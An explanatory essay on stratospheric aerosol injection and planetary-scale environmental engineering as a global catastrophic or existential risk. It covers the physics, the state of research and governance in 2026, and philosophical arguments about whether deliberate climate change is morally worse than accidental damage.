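# Deliberate planetary-scale environmental engineering as an existential risk, and how it differs from accidental climate damage

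## What geoengineering and existential risk mean

Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the Earth system to counter climate change. The most studied proposal is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), in which aircraft would release reflective particles, or gases that turn into them, high in the atmosphere to slightly reduce the sunlight reaching the ground. Nobody has yet done this on a large scale, but people have already changed the climate as a by-product of burning fuel. The average surface temperature over 2015–2024 was about 1.24°C above its pre-industrial level, according to *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a policy briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. We need to define a global catastrophe before we can judge whether a deliberate change of comparable size could cause one, and whether being deliberate makes it any more or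 less dangerous.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The usual meaning of "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). A car theft is personal in scope and endurable in intensity, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, and threaten to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition covers cases in which people survive but can never recover, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation.

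Most disasters, even very large ones, are not existential. Bostrom listed moderate global warming and a world war fought with conventional weapons among the endurable global risks, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that an endurable risk can still be horrible and unacceptable.

Global catastrophic risk is the wider category. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, described it loosely, as a risk with the potential to "wreak death and destruction on a global scale". *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021), a study of the worst outcomes that SAI might contribute to, uses a more specific threshold of a plausible loss of 10 to 25% of the world's population, together with disruption of at least one critical global system. At the current population of just over eight billion, that is roughly 800 million to two billion deaths. A failed monsoon that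 starved tens of millions of people would fall below this threshold.

Extinction would kill only about four times as many people as the upper end of that range. The gap between the two categories is much larger if people who would never be born are counted. Roughly 130 million children are born each year. If humanity would otherwise have lasted another 10,000 years at that rate, extinction would prevent about 1.3 trillion births, some 650 times the two billion deaths. Over a million years, the ratio is 65,000. Most of those births could still happen after a catastrophe that humanity survives. This calculation matters only to someone who regards the absence of future people as a loss. Someone who counts only the living will see a four- to tenfold difference, which is large but would not justify treating existential risk as a separate category.

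In Bostrom's usage, a risk can also exist where the danger later turns out to have been imaginary. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved were concerned that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as the first man-made existential risk, because decisions should depend on the probability that people can reasonably assign with the knowledge they have. The same reasoning applies to any first attempt to deliberately alter the whole planet's climate, where ignorance about the outcome is part of the risk.

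### What counts as geoengineering

Definitions of geoengineering vary in their details, but most describe a deliberate, planned intervention whose effects reach whole regions or the entire planet, according to *Geoengineering* (2023), a paper by the Council of the European Union's in-house research team. The scope of "deliberate" is disputed because people who burn coal today know the effects of its emissions.

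Many definitions of geoengineering also specify its purpose. Lazard (2026), in the collection *Planetary Power*, cites the World Climate Research Programme, which limits the term to manipulations that aim to counteract human-caused climate change. Under that definition, a government that sprayed the stratosphere to ruin a rival's harvests would not be doing geoengineering, even if it used the same aircraft and particles. "Planetary-scale intervention" is a more useful name for the wider class of deliberate projects that affect the whole Earth, whatever their purpose. Geoengineering is the main present example.

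The methods fall into two families. Carbon dioxide removal addresses the cause of the warming by taking the gas out of the air, for instance by planting forests, fertilising the ocean so that plankton absorb more carbon, or capturing the gas with machines and burying it. Solar radiation modification (SRM) offsets part of the warming by reflecting more sunlight, but leaves the greenhouse gases in place. The warming it offsets, called masked warming, would appear if SRM stopped while the gases remained. SRM also does not stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, since that comes directly from the carbon dioxide they absorb. The two families are so different that some writers reserve "geoengineering" for SRM alone.

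The "M" in SRM once stood for "management". The Royal Society now prefers "modification" because "management" might imply more control than is currently possible.

Supporters of SRM research usually present SRM as a supplement to the other measures. According to SRM360, a media site about SRM, ending carbon dioxide emissions would stop global warming but not reverse it, carbon removal could then bring temperatures down slowly, and SRM could offset the warming while the other two took effect. This sequence is optimistic, because SRM could also be used without cutting emissions.

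SAI is one of several forms of SRM. The main alternative in the scientific literature is marine cloud brightening, in which ships would spray fine sea salt into low clouds. The clouds would then form more, smaller droplets and reflect more light. Salt particles at that height last for days at most, and the Royal Society estimates that 1°C of global cooling might take about 27,000 sprayers running continuously at perfect efficiency. Some people have also advocated mirrors in space and paler crops. The Royal Society polled active SRM researchers, who rated most of these other ideas well below SAI and cloud brightening in their potential to cool the planet.

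Weather modification differs from geoengineering, although people often confuse them. The usual example is cloud seeding, which releases particles such as silver iodide into clouds to try to produce rain or snow. It acts on particular clouds over hours or days, whereas geoengineering would shift the climate over years. The distinction can become less clear when a weather project grows. China's Tianhe ("Sky River") project is meant to release silver iodide from tens of thousands of fuel-burning chambers across the Tibetan mountains. The Council's researchers, who call it a geoengineering project, wrote in 2023 that China had started to deploy the chambers and that the project would eventually cover an area three times the size of Spain. However, the project is meant to relieve drought in northern China and would not change the planet's overall temperature.

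### How stratospheric aerosols cool the Earth

The Earth's temperature holds steady when the sunlight it absorbs matches the infrared heat it emits to space. Clouds, airborne particles, gases and the surface reflect about 30% of incoming sunlight. Greenhouse gases trap some of the outgoing heat. The carbon dioxide that people have added since pre-industrial times has upset the balance by about 2.3 watts per square metre of the planet, and the surface warms until it emits enough extra heat to restore the balance. SRM would instead restore it by increasing the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects.

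In the version of SAI that modellers simulate most often, the process runs as follows:

1. Aircraft release sulphur dioxide gas into the stratosphere, the calm layer that begins about 8 km up near the poles and about 20 km up in the tropics.
2. Over roughly a month, chemical reactions turn the gas into tiny sulphate droplets.
3. Winds spread the droplets around the hemisphere within a few months. Unless the release is near the equator, few of them cross into the other hemisphere.
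4. The droplets scatter sunlight, sending some of it back to space, and the surface below cools.
5. The droplets sink out of the stratosphere, typically within a year or two, and the lower atmosphere clears them in days or weeks.

The scheme is practical because the particles are released at high altitude. Near the ground, they would drop out of the air before travelling far. Even particles released high up eventually come down, so the flights would have to continue for as long as people wanted the cooling. Carbon dioxide lasts far longer. The Royal Society estimates that natural processes remove about 40% of any given release in 20 years and another 20% over a century, but that a fifth is still in the air after 1,000 years. People might therefore have to renew an aerosol layer for many decades or even centuries, depending on how fast they cut emissions and removed carbon. If the flights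 stopped for good, the masked warming would return within a decade or two, a danger known as termination shock.

Volcanoes provide a natural example of planetary cooling. On 15 June 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw gas and ash more than 20 km into the air. NASA's *Volcanos and Climate Change* puts the total at about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide and ash; the Royal Society gives around 15 million tonnes for the sulphur dioxide alone. The resulting droplets made the stratosphere between 10 and 100 times as opaque as usual. NASA reports that scientists measured a fall of about 0.6°C in the average global temperature over the next 15 months, and that the cooling lasted almost two years. Other estimates are lower, at about 0.5°C from the Council's researchers and a peak of around 0.3°C from the Royal Society. Temperatures also vary from year to year for other reasons, which makes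 the eruption's effect hard to isolate, but all three estimates indicate that a single event measurably cooled the whole planet.

Holding the planet about 1°C cooler would take roughly as much sulphur dioxide every year as Pinatubo released, according to the summary edition of the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification*. Yearly injections would cool the Earth more than the single eruption did because the oceans respond slowly. In model simulations, about half of the full temperature response to a lasting change arrives within ten years, and Pinatubo's droplets were gone long before that.

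Cooling the planet by 1°C would take around 1,800 flights a day, according to an estimate cited by the Royal Society, while London's Heathrow airport handles some 650 take-offs a day. Each flight would carry 15 tonnes, which comes to about ten million tonnes a year. Existing large aircraft can carry such loads to the stratosphere only at high latitudes, where it begins lower down but the droplets fall out sooner, so an efficient programme would need new planes. Estimates of how much sulphur a given cooling requires still differ by more than a factor of two. A second degree of cooling would take more sulphur than the first, because injecting more sulphur dioxide makes the droplets larger, and larger droplets scatter light less efficiently and sink faster. Simulations suggest that this loss of efficiency becomes significant above 10 to 20 million tonnes a year, close to the amount needed for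 the first degree.

The Pinatubo eruption is good evidence that sulphate droplets cool the planet, but much weaker evidence of what they would do over decades. After a single eruption, the land cools much faster than the sea, and the episode ends before slow features of the climate have adjusted. Pinatubo therefore offers little guidance on how a permanent layer of droplets might affect, for example, the El Niño cycle. For such questions researchers rely on climate models, whose projections are fairly consistent for average temperature but much less so for rainfall in particular regions.

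### The state of the field in late 2026

SAI was still a proposal in December 2026. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026) said that month that the world had not decided whether to use it. Governments had twice brought resolutions on SRM to the UN Environment Assembly without adopting either. Research was growing quickly. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk science, was running a £56.8 million programme that included governance studies and, by the Royal Society's account, small outdoor experiments. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) acknowledges that scientists do not yet understand the effects well enough, and that there is no agreement on who would decide about using the technology. Philanthropists and companies that hope to sell cooling were also putting money into the field. In October, more than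 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the summit as a hesitant public debut for a field still divided over money, governance and deployment.

In a recent assessment, the Royal Society found robust evidence that SRM, if countries coordinated it across both hemispheres, could lower the global average temperature and reduce many of the harms of warming, including sea-level rise and wildfires. It was much less certain about the effects on particular regions, some of which might fare worse, and it concluded that SRM could at best supplement emissions cuts. It also allowed that policymakers might one day judge SRM the less bad of two bad options.

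The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) sounded more negative. Its working paper of 12 May 2026 found that present scientific knowledge "does not support SRM as a viable climate response". The reasons, according to the summary of findings that de Richter (2026) reproduced for an online discussion group in *UNEP: Working Paper on Solar Radiation Modification*, are that the feasibility, effectiveness and safety of the methods remain deeply uncertain, that the models rely heavily on idealised assumptions, and that most of the research comes from high-income countries, with little involvement from the people most exposed to climate harm. UNEP would allow research as a limited scientific inquiry under globally coordinated oversight. *Precaution Means Non-Use*, a response from campaigners who want governments to rule the technology out, welcomed UNEP's candour about the limits of existing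 research.

Several specialists objected to the headline finding, which UNEP had also used as the paper's subtitle. In SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts*, the Ghanaian climate scientist Kwesi Quagraine argues that the major assessments support the claim that the evidence is too thin to justify deployment, but not the claim that the evidence shows SRM is not viable. UNEP's own summary fits the first claim better, since most of it concerns what scientists do not yet know. Josh Horton, who studies the politics of solar geoengineering, objected to one of UNEP's stated reasons, that SRM does not address the root cause of climate change. Adaptation does not address it either, yet UNEP recommends adaptation. UNEP and the Royal Society are therefore closer on the science than their headlines suggest. Both regard SRM as no substitute for cutting emissions, and both doubt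 that today's models can predict its effects on a particular region.

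## Where deliberate change ends and accidental damage begins

Definitions of geoengineering depend on the word "deliberate", which can mean several things. A power company burns coal deliberately, and its managers have known for decades that this warms the planet, but warming is not their aim. Aircraft crews spraying sulphur dioxide would be acting deliberately in a stronger sense, because they would be trying to change the climate. A government that wanted the spraying to cause a famine abroad would also be doing harm deliberately. People who argue about whether geoengineering is worse than pollution often switch between these meanings.

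### Three questions

Three questions keep the meanings apart:

1. Did somebody carry out the act on purpose?
2. Did they seek the change in the environment, as an end or as a means?
3. Did they seek to harm anyone?

People who cause ordinary climate damage mean to drive and to heat their homes, but they are not trying to warm the planet or do harm. In well-meant geoengineering, people intend to change the environment but not to cause harm. In hostile use, they intend the harm as well. When an oil tanker runs aground, even the act itself is unintended, but hardly any large human influence on the climate is accidental to that degree.

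One way to tell whether someone seeks an effect is to ask whether they would consider their plan a failure without it. The power company doesn't seek warming, because it would sell just as much electricity if carbon dioxide had no effect on the climate. The flights that release sulphate droplets, however, would be pointless if the droplets didn't cool the Earth. If the droplets cooled the Earth without causing any droughts, a well-meaning operator would be delighted, but one who hoped to starve a rival would have failed.

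This test concerns what people want, which can differ from what they know. The philosopher Christopher Preston (2017), in *Carbon Emissions, Stratospheric Aerosol Injection, and Unintended Harms*, divides the history of human influence on the atmosphere into four phases. At first the influence was negligible. Then it grew without anyone knowing, though scholars disagree about whether this began with the first clearing of forests for crops or with the spread of fossil fuels. In the late twentieth century it became widely known, but nobody wanted it. SAI would begin the fourth phase, in which people both knew about their influence and wanted it. The three questions give the same answers for a Victorian mill owner and a modern oil executive, although only the executive knows about the warming, so it helps to record separately whether people foresaw the effect.

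### Hard cases

| Case | Act on purpose? | Environmental change sought? | Harm sought? | Climate effect foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions after decades of warnings | Yes | No | No | Yes, widely |
| The 2020 limit on sulphur in ship fuel | Yes | Cleaner air, yes; warming, no | No | Yes, by specialists |
| Particles from satellite launches and re-entry | Yes | No | No | Only recently |
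| A probe to the Earth's core that releases greenhouse gases (hypothetical) | Yes | No | No | No |

Carbon emissions are easy to place in the table, but they are accidental only in the sense that nobody wants the damage. People usually stop causing an accident once they notice it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, writes that the threat was firmly established in 1990, when the UN's climate science panel published its first report. Over the next 15 years, global emissions rose by almost 30%, from about 6.2 to 8.0 billion tonnes of carbon a year.

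The shipping rules are harder to classify. In January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, cut the permitted sulphur content of most ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%, mainly to protect people from air pollution. But the sulphur had also been cooling the planet by forming particles that reflected sunlight and brightened low clouds, so cutting it caused some warming. Most modelling studies put this warming at between a few hundredths and a tenth of a degree Celsius, though some estimates are higher. As Gardiner recounts, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen had already pointed out in 2006 that cleaning up sulphur pollution would add to global warming, perhaps dramatically.

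The regulators sought one environmental change and accepted another as a side effect, so the second question needs a separate answer for each effect. If they had instead told ships to keep burning dirty fuel because the haze was cooling the planet, the same smoke, physically unchanged, would have become a form of geoengineering.

Rockets now add particles much higher up. In *Radiative Forcing and Ozone Depletion of a Decade of Satellite Megaconstellation Missions*, Barker, Marais and colleagues (2026) compiled the emissions from launches and re-entries in 2020–2022, projected them to 2029 and ran them through a model of atmospheric chemistry. Most of the rockets that launch the big satellite networks burn kerosene, which produces soot. The soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the upper atmosphere and cools the air below because less sunlight reaches it. In the model, this soot disturbs the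 Earth's energy balance more than 500 times as much per unit of mass as soot from sources on the ground.

All space missions together would still have a tiny effect by 2029, reducing the energy reaching the lower atmosphere and surface by 6.4 thousandths of a watt per square metre after allowing for the warming of the stratosphere. The carbon dioxide people have added has an effect about 360 times larger in the opposite direction. Satellite networks would account for 42% of the space missions' effect, but Barker and colleagues assumed that these networks' emissions would keep growing by 28% a year, doubling in less than three years. They also call for measurements to check the model. Ryan Whalen, in the science site The Debrief, quotes Barker as saying that the soot affects the climate much less than other industrial sources do, but that its potency is a reason to act early.

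Space.com reported the results under the headline *SpaceX Starlink and other satellite megaconstellations are creating an 'unregulated geoengineering experiment'*. The comparison with geoengineering is fair as physics, since soot and sulphate droplets both reduce the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere. But no launch company is trying to cool the Earth, and none would consider a launch a failure if the soot had no effect. Since the study came out, though, the companies can no longer say they weren't told about the effect.

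The last case is a thought experiment. In May 2003 the planetary scientist David Stevenson proposed sending a probe to the Earth's core inside a mass of at least 100,000 tonnes of molten iron. The iron would sink through a crack in the Earth and reach the core in about a week. Opening the crack might take a thermonuclear explosion of several megatonnes. In *Geo-engineering Gone Awry*, Ćirković and Cathcart (2003) imagine greenhouse gases erupting through the crack from the Earth's crust and mantle until the planet grows too hot for people to survive. They suggest that other civilisations may have destroyed themselves with similar projects, which would help explain why astronomers have found no sign of them. The geology is highly speculative, and it is a separate question whether greenhouse heating could run away like this.

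Despite the paper's title, nobody in its scenario is trying to change the climate. The engineers act "for a noble purpose" without understanding the danger, and Ćirković and Cathcart call the outcome inadvertent. The answers to the three questions are yes, no and no, the same as for a commuter's exhaust fumes, although the result here is human extinction. The questions therefore help to sort out who is responsible for what, but they can't be used to predict how bad the outcome will be.

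### The argument for treating deliberate and accidental change alike

Scientists who study SRM sometimes ask what could be wrong with changing the climate on purpose to reduce risk, given that people are already changing it and making it more dangerous. The philosopher David Morrow (2014), in *Starting a Flood to Stop a Fire?*, examined this line of thought. Danielle Holstein (2015), in *Solar Radiation Management Through an Ethical Lens*, a master's thesis that criticises Morrow, reproduces his formal version of it. In outline:

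1. People know that their greenhouse gas emissions are making humanity's future significantly riskier.
2. "Responsible SRM" means any form of SRM that we can be very confident would leave humanity with lower risks than any climate it could reasonably expect without engineering.
3. When humanity faces great risk, an action that lowers the risk is permissible, provided that no feasible alternative would lower it more and no moral constraint forbids the action.
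4. No moral constraint forbids responsible SRM.
5. Responsible SRM, if it is possible, is therefore permissible whenever it would lower the risk more than feasible emissions cuts and adaptation would.

Morrow disputes the fourth step using two principles that many people accept in everyday life, the doctrine of double effect and the doctrine of doing and allowing. He concludes that these principles make solar radiation management (SRM) harder to justify but don't rule it out.

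### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect, which grew out of Catholic moral theology, holds that causing harm intentionally is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. On this view, a pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that some people living nearby will die, does less wrong than a pilot who bombs the houses to spread terror. Criminal law makes a related distinction when it treats murder as worse than manslaughter.

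Preston uses a standard version with four conditions. A person who causes harm can claim some protection from blame if:

- the person's final aim is good;
- the means are morally acceptable;
- the person does not want the harm, either for its own sake or as a means;
- the good is important enough to justify the harm.

He then compares a carbon polluter with a well-meaning climate engineer. He supposes that the same agent does both, and that the engineer has overwhelming evidence that SAI would do more good than harm. The polluter wants to raise living standards, uses a means that is not wrong in itself, and does not want the warming. It is doubtful that the benefit justifies the damage, but the case is plausible where the emissions lift people out of extreme poverty. The engineer wants to reduce the harms of warming and does not want anyone to lose rainfall. Philosophers dispute whether the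 engineer's means are acceptable, because some think that managing the global climate is wrong in itself. If it isn't, the polluter and the engineer have the same protection.

The doctrine of double effect condemns people who seek harm, but a well-meaning engineer seeks only to change the environment. The most common moral objection to deliberate climate change uses this doctrine to judge the engineer worse than the polluter, which confuses intending to change the environment with intending harm.

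Preston goes further and argues that the engineer might be less to blame than the polluter. The harms of warming are already visible. Those of SAI are uncertain, and researchers might learn to steer them away from the people least able to bear them. The engineer would also be choosing the lesser of two evils under pressure and trying to prevent deaths, while many emissions in rich countries come from luxuries.

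Some of these reasons are weak. Not knowing who will be harmed is a poor excuse, as it would be for a man who fires into a crowd. The appeal to pressure is also odd, because Preston's simplification treats the engineer and the polluter as the same agent, who would therefore have created the emergency. *Calculating the Incalculable*, a published reply, objects that the comparison requires measuring climate harms and tracing each one to its cause, and that Preston says little about how those harms would be distributed. The distinction between luxury and subsistence emissions holds up better, since an airline passenger on a weekend break has a much poorer excuse than a farmer running a diesel pump.

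Morrow concedes that double effect alone does not separate the engineer from the motorist. He adds the closeness thesis, under which an unwanted effect counts as intended if it is close enough to what the person is aiming at. In the philosopher Philippa Foot's classic example, a fat man is stuck in the only exit of a flooding cave, and the people trapped behind him blow the exit open with dynamite. They can hardly say that they meant only to clear the rock and that his death was a side effect. Morrow argues that a harmful change in the climate is close to the change an engineer intends but far from anything a motorist intends.

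Holstein replies that Morrow should consider the intentions of oil companies and politicians rather than those of individual motorists, who have little power over the climate and few alternatives. She argues that environmental damage follows so obviously and immediately from an oil company's product that it should count as intended too. She also calls the damage a necessary condition of the company's profits, which overstates the case. Selling oil necessarily produces carbon dioxide, but the company would earn just as much if carbon dioxide were harmless.

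The disagreement depends on whether "close" means similar in kind or inseparable in practice. If it means similar in kind, Morrow is right, since cooling and drought are both changes in the climate. If it means inseparable, the closeness thesis counts more heavily against the polluter than the engineer, because nobody can burn oil in the open air without releasing carbon dioxide, whereas a failed monsoon might depend on where and how the aircraft released the particles. The cave example fits this second meaning better, because the explosion could not clear the exit without killing the man. The thesis would then count against an engineer only for harms that no design of the programme could avoid.

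### Doing and allowing

The other principle is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. By Morrow's definition, people do harm if they start or sustain the chain of events that leads to it, and merely allow harm if they let a chain run that they neither started nor sustain. In his example, a wildfire is about to burn the edge of a city. The government could put it out by opening a dam, but the water would destroy a small town that the fire does not threaten. Opening the dam would do harm, whereas letting the fire burn would only allow it, so the damage prevented would have to be much larger than the damage caused to justify opening the dam.

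Morrow compares global warming to the fire and solar radiation management (SRM) to the flood. SRM would endanger some people who might otherwise have been safe in order to protect others. Endangering them counts morally against SRM even if it reduces total harm.

But the comparison is unfair to the engineer in one respect, because countries that keep emitting are still contributing to warming, and Morrow's own definition counts sustaining a harmful process as doing harm. Holstein points out that governments help sustain warming by subsidising fossil fuels. A large emitter is therefore choosing between two ways of doing harm. The contrast between doing and allowing properly applies only to countries that contribute little to warming, such as a poor island state, so the doctrine would count most heavily against SRM by the countries least responsible for the problem, which is a strange result.

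Patrick Taylor Smith (2014), in *Redirecting Threats*, offers a different reply. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can switch it to a track where it will kill one. Many people think switching the tram is permissible, although they would not accept killing a healthy person to give his organs to five patients. The bystander redirects an existing threat rather than creating a new one. Smith suggests that SRM likewise redirects sunlight that would otherwise do damage.

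He accepts that this does not cover every harm. If switching the tram threw off splinters that injured somebody beside the track, that injury would need a stronger justification. Changes in rainfall caused by the particles might be like the splinters. Since rainfall is among the main worries about SAI, the reply leaves much of Morrow's objection unanswered. Smith himself thinks SRM must meet an especially high standard of justification even if it is only a redirection.

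Holstein raises two more objections. The first is that the fire and the tram leave only two options, while governments facing climate change can also cut emissions. That is a good reason to cut emissions, but it doesn't show that SRM and warming are morally alike. The second is that the flood is certain to destroy the town, whereas SRM only threatens harm. This difference matters less than it seems to, because a small risk to each of the more than eight billion people affected makes it almost certain that somebody will suffer.

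### Jamieson's conditions

Before Morrow's paper, Dale Jamieson (1996) had asked in *Ethics and Intentional Climate Change* what conditions a deliberate project would have to meet to be acceptable. He proposed that it must be technically feasible, have consequences that people can predict reliably, leave the world socially and economically better off than the alternatives would, and not seriously and systematically violate important ethical principles.

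Jamieson thought the prediction requirement was far from being met, because new technologies often have unexpected side effects, experts tend to be overconfident, and the climate is extremely complex. This uncertainty also makes it hard to judge whether the world would be better off. Even with perfect predictions, people would disagree about what "better off" means. Economists sometimes call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Jamieson objected that the winners may never actually do so, so a project could pass that test while making the rich richer and the poor poorer.

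Jamieson named three ethical considerations that bear on the final condition. The first is consent. A decision that affects everyone should in some way represent everyone, and it would be wrong to change poor people's climate without their agreement, even if they would benefit. The second is a prohibition on irreversible changes, which take choices away from future people and prevent anyone from correcting mistakes. The third is the importance of learning to live with nature. He feared that even a successful project would reinforce human arrogance, which might eventually do more damage than the warming. That fear is hard to test, and the other two considerations are much stronger grounds for objecting.

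Jamieson rejected the claim that intended effects are worse than foreseen ones. He described it as a central part of common-sense morality, but argued that people are sometimes as responsible for what they knowingly cause as for what they intend. The book chapter *Climate Engineering and the Future of Justice* cites him for the view that climate engineering is ethically distinctive because it is deliberate. He did set special conditions for deliberate projects, but most of his reasons apply equally to burning coal. He pointed out that the poor did not consent to global warming either, and that it may prove impossible to reverse.

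The practical difference is that somebody must decide to start a geoengineering programme, so other people can judge that decision against a standard in advance. The fossil fuel economy grew without any such decision. SAI still fails Jamieson's standard, because models give conflicting predictions of its effects on regional rainfall and no body can consent on behalf of the world. Jamieson nevertheless reluctantly supported research, because geoengineering might one day be the lesser of two evils. He wanted ethical review built into the research from the start, since scientists who develop a technology often lobby for its use.

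### The lesser evil

The lesser-evil argument is now one of the most common defences of research into SAI. Its proponents say that cutting emissions is by far the best policy, but that governments have made little progress and may not make much more. Some decades from now, people may therefore have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, and they should choose geoengineering because it is less bad. They will be able to do so only if scientists have done the research, so it should start now. Blackstock, Battisti and colleagues (2009), in *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies*, drew up a technical research plan for such a situation, defined as one where severe consequences arrive too quickly for even immediate emissions cuts to avert much of the damage.

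Gardiner replies that the emergency may never happen, and that research could make it more likely by giving governments an excuse to delay. He also lists other ways to prepare for it or prevent it, such as a crash programme to develop very cheap clean energy, a stockpile of solar panels, or a well-funded system for climate refugees. To show the gap in the reasoning, he parodies it with a parent who argues that climate chaos might one day force the family to fight for survival, that fighting would be better than starving, and that the children should therefore leave school now and train for combat. Even if the premises are true, most people would say the parent should be working to prevent the chaos.

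His most important reply concerns responsibility. The argument is about what "we" will have to choose, but the people who create the emergency and the people who face it will mostly belong to different generations. People who put others in a terrible position through their own moral failure owe them more than a bad way out. Gardiner suggests that the present generation might owe its successors a very large compensation fund, or might have to take serious risks itself on their behalf. It would owe them even more if it failed to cut emissions partly because it expected them to counter the warming with SAI. Warming that people allow for that reason is even less accidental than the carbon emissions in the table.

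Gardiner also argues that a justified choice can still leave a moral stain. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother must choose which of her two children the Nazis will kill, or else lose both. She saves her son and never recovers. On one view she did nothing wrong and should not blame herself, while on another the choice marred her life even though it was defensible. People who chose geoengineering as the lesser evil might be in a similar position, because they would be harming innocents who might otherwise have been safe.

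In *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument* (2015), Toby Svoboda proposes a less drastic account. "Agent-regret" is the regret people feel about harm their own actions caused, even when they were not at fault. A lorry driver who kills a child without being careless will feel it, and we would think less of him if he didn't. On this account, geoengineering in an emergency could be right and still leave those who ordered it with something to regret.

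Gardiner is right that the argument does not show that research is the best preparation, or that it is enough. The idea of a moral stain is less helpful for deciding what to do in a real emergency, since refusing to act would harm more people. Either way, as Gardiner (2013) points out in *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering*, asking only whether a desperate country would be justified in acting hides other ethical questions, including who made the country desperate.

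### What intention changes in practice

Consequentialists judge actions only by their results, so they think a drought that kills a million people is equally bad whether somebody wanted it, foresaw it or had no idea it would happen. For them, intention matters only if it affects how likely the harm is or how people respond to it.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two approaches are. Suppose unchecked warming carries a 2% chance of a global catastrophe, and SAI would cut this to 1% but add a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe of its own. The total falls to 1.5%, so a consequentialist who considered only these risks would choose SAI. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it, and who regards the warming as harm merely allowed, will give extra weight to the added 0.5%. If they count it as twice as bad, the two options come out equal, and if they count it as worse than that,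 they should reject SAI. Moral constraints could therefore decide a close case, but they would have to be very strong to outweigh a large difference in risk.

Intention affects the probability of catastrophe because people adjust their actions to get the result they want. If the first year of spraying produced too little cooling, a well-meaning operator would spray more, and if it caused a drought, they would try to avoid causing another. A hostile operator would repeat whatever caused the most damage. The risk of catastrophe therefore depends heavily on whether someone intends harm, and less on whether they intend to change the environment. Intending to change the environment can even be reassuring, since it usually means that someone is watching the results.

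Control is the clearest practical difference between SAI and carbon emissions. The operators of an SAI programme could choose how much to spray, where to spray it and when to stop. Nobody sets the level of the world's emissions, which come from billions of separate decisions. But controlling the spraying would not guarantee control over the climate, and an operator who assumed it did could be more dangerous than one who knew the effects were uncertain.

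The two also differ in how easily people could reverse them. The droplets would clear from the air far sooner than the carbon dioxide. Jamieson warned, however, that stopping an intervention does not necessarily undo the changes it has started. Stopping SAI would also bring back the warming it had masked, and Gardiner notes that many scientists think a long-running programme would in effect commit people to continuing it indefinitely.

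Responsibility would be much easier to assign for stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) than for emissions. Billions of people share the blame for global warming, very unequally, and almost nobody feels that they personally caused a particular flood. An SAI programme would have an identifiable operator. Scientists might be unable to say whether the spraying had caused a given drought, but the farmers who lost their crops and their government would know whom to accuse.

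## How lists of catastrophic risks place deliberate interventions

Researchers who study global catastrophes sort them mainly to work out how to prevent them, which is a different job from deciding who is to blame. Deliberate changes to the climate fit awkwardly into most of their schemes, because such a change can resemble pollution, an industrial accident or an act of war. Three cases bring this out:

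- People go on burning fuel until the warming becomes catastrophic.
- A group of governments starts an SAI programme to protect people from the heat, and it fails disastrously.
- A government sprays the stratosphere to ruin a rival's harvests.

Few of the schemes explicitly cover all three, so placing these interventions often means applying a definition to a case it was not written for.

### Nature, mistakes and malice

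Bostrom and Cirkovic divided their 2008 book into risks from nature, risks from unintended consequences and risks from hostile acts. Asteroids and supervolcanoes come under nature, and nuclear war and nuclear terrorism under hostile acts. Climate change is among the unintended consequences, along with pandemics, artificial intelligence and physics experiments. The failed SAI programme belongs there too, since nobody wanted the harm, while the attack on a rival's harvests belongs under hostile acts. This division uses only one of the three questions about intention, whether anybody meant harm, so deliberate and accidental changes to the environment can fall into the same category.

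The middle category, unintended consequences, is too broad to guide prevention. The label suggests that people need better forecasts, which is reasonable advice for a physics laboratory or an SAI programme. But governments have had forecasts of global warming for decades. A better climate model would not change their incentives, because each country gets the full benefit of the fuel it burns and shares the damage with everyone else.

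According to Baum's (2009) review of the book, the editors acknowledged that their categories were fuzzy, because a risk can come from a mixture of intended and unintended acts. SAI that caused a drought would be such a mixture. Sabotage would be even harder to classify. If an enemy destroyed the aircraft of a well-meant programme and the masked warming returned, the catastrophe would belong under both mistakes and malice.

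The book's threshold for a catastrophe also affects what gets onto the list. Baum puts it at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, so a famine that killed 30 million people would count, though it would not meet the 10% threshold.

A more recent review, ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), separates threats largely unrelated to human activity from those that people cause or strongly influence. Even natural pandemics fall in the second group, because contact between people, and between people and their environment, contributes so much to their spread. This division avoids the question of motive, but it puts all three climate cases in the same group.

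### Following a disaster from start to finish

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) starts from the damage instead. It breaks each scenario into the critical system that fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people do not prevent or limit it. In its example of an asteroid impact, dust spreads through the atmosphere and blocks the sunlight that crops need, and people cannot prevent the disaster because they lack the technology to deflect the asteroid.

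Avin and colleagues include termination shock after geoengineering among their eight worked scenarios. Ordinary global warming is not among the eight, although they say that their selection is far from complete. They also say that the spread of designs and manufacturing skills could make it possible for one country to deploy geoengineering on its own, or for someone to release a home-made pathogen. The comparison is a little strained, because a fleet making hundreds of flights a day can't be hidden the way a flask of pathogen can.

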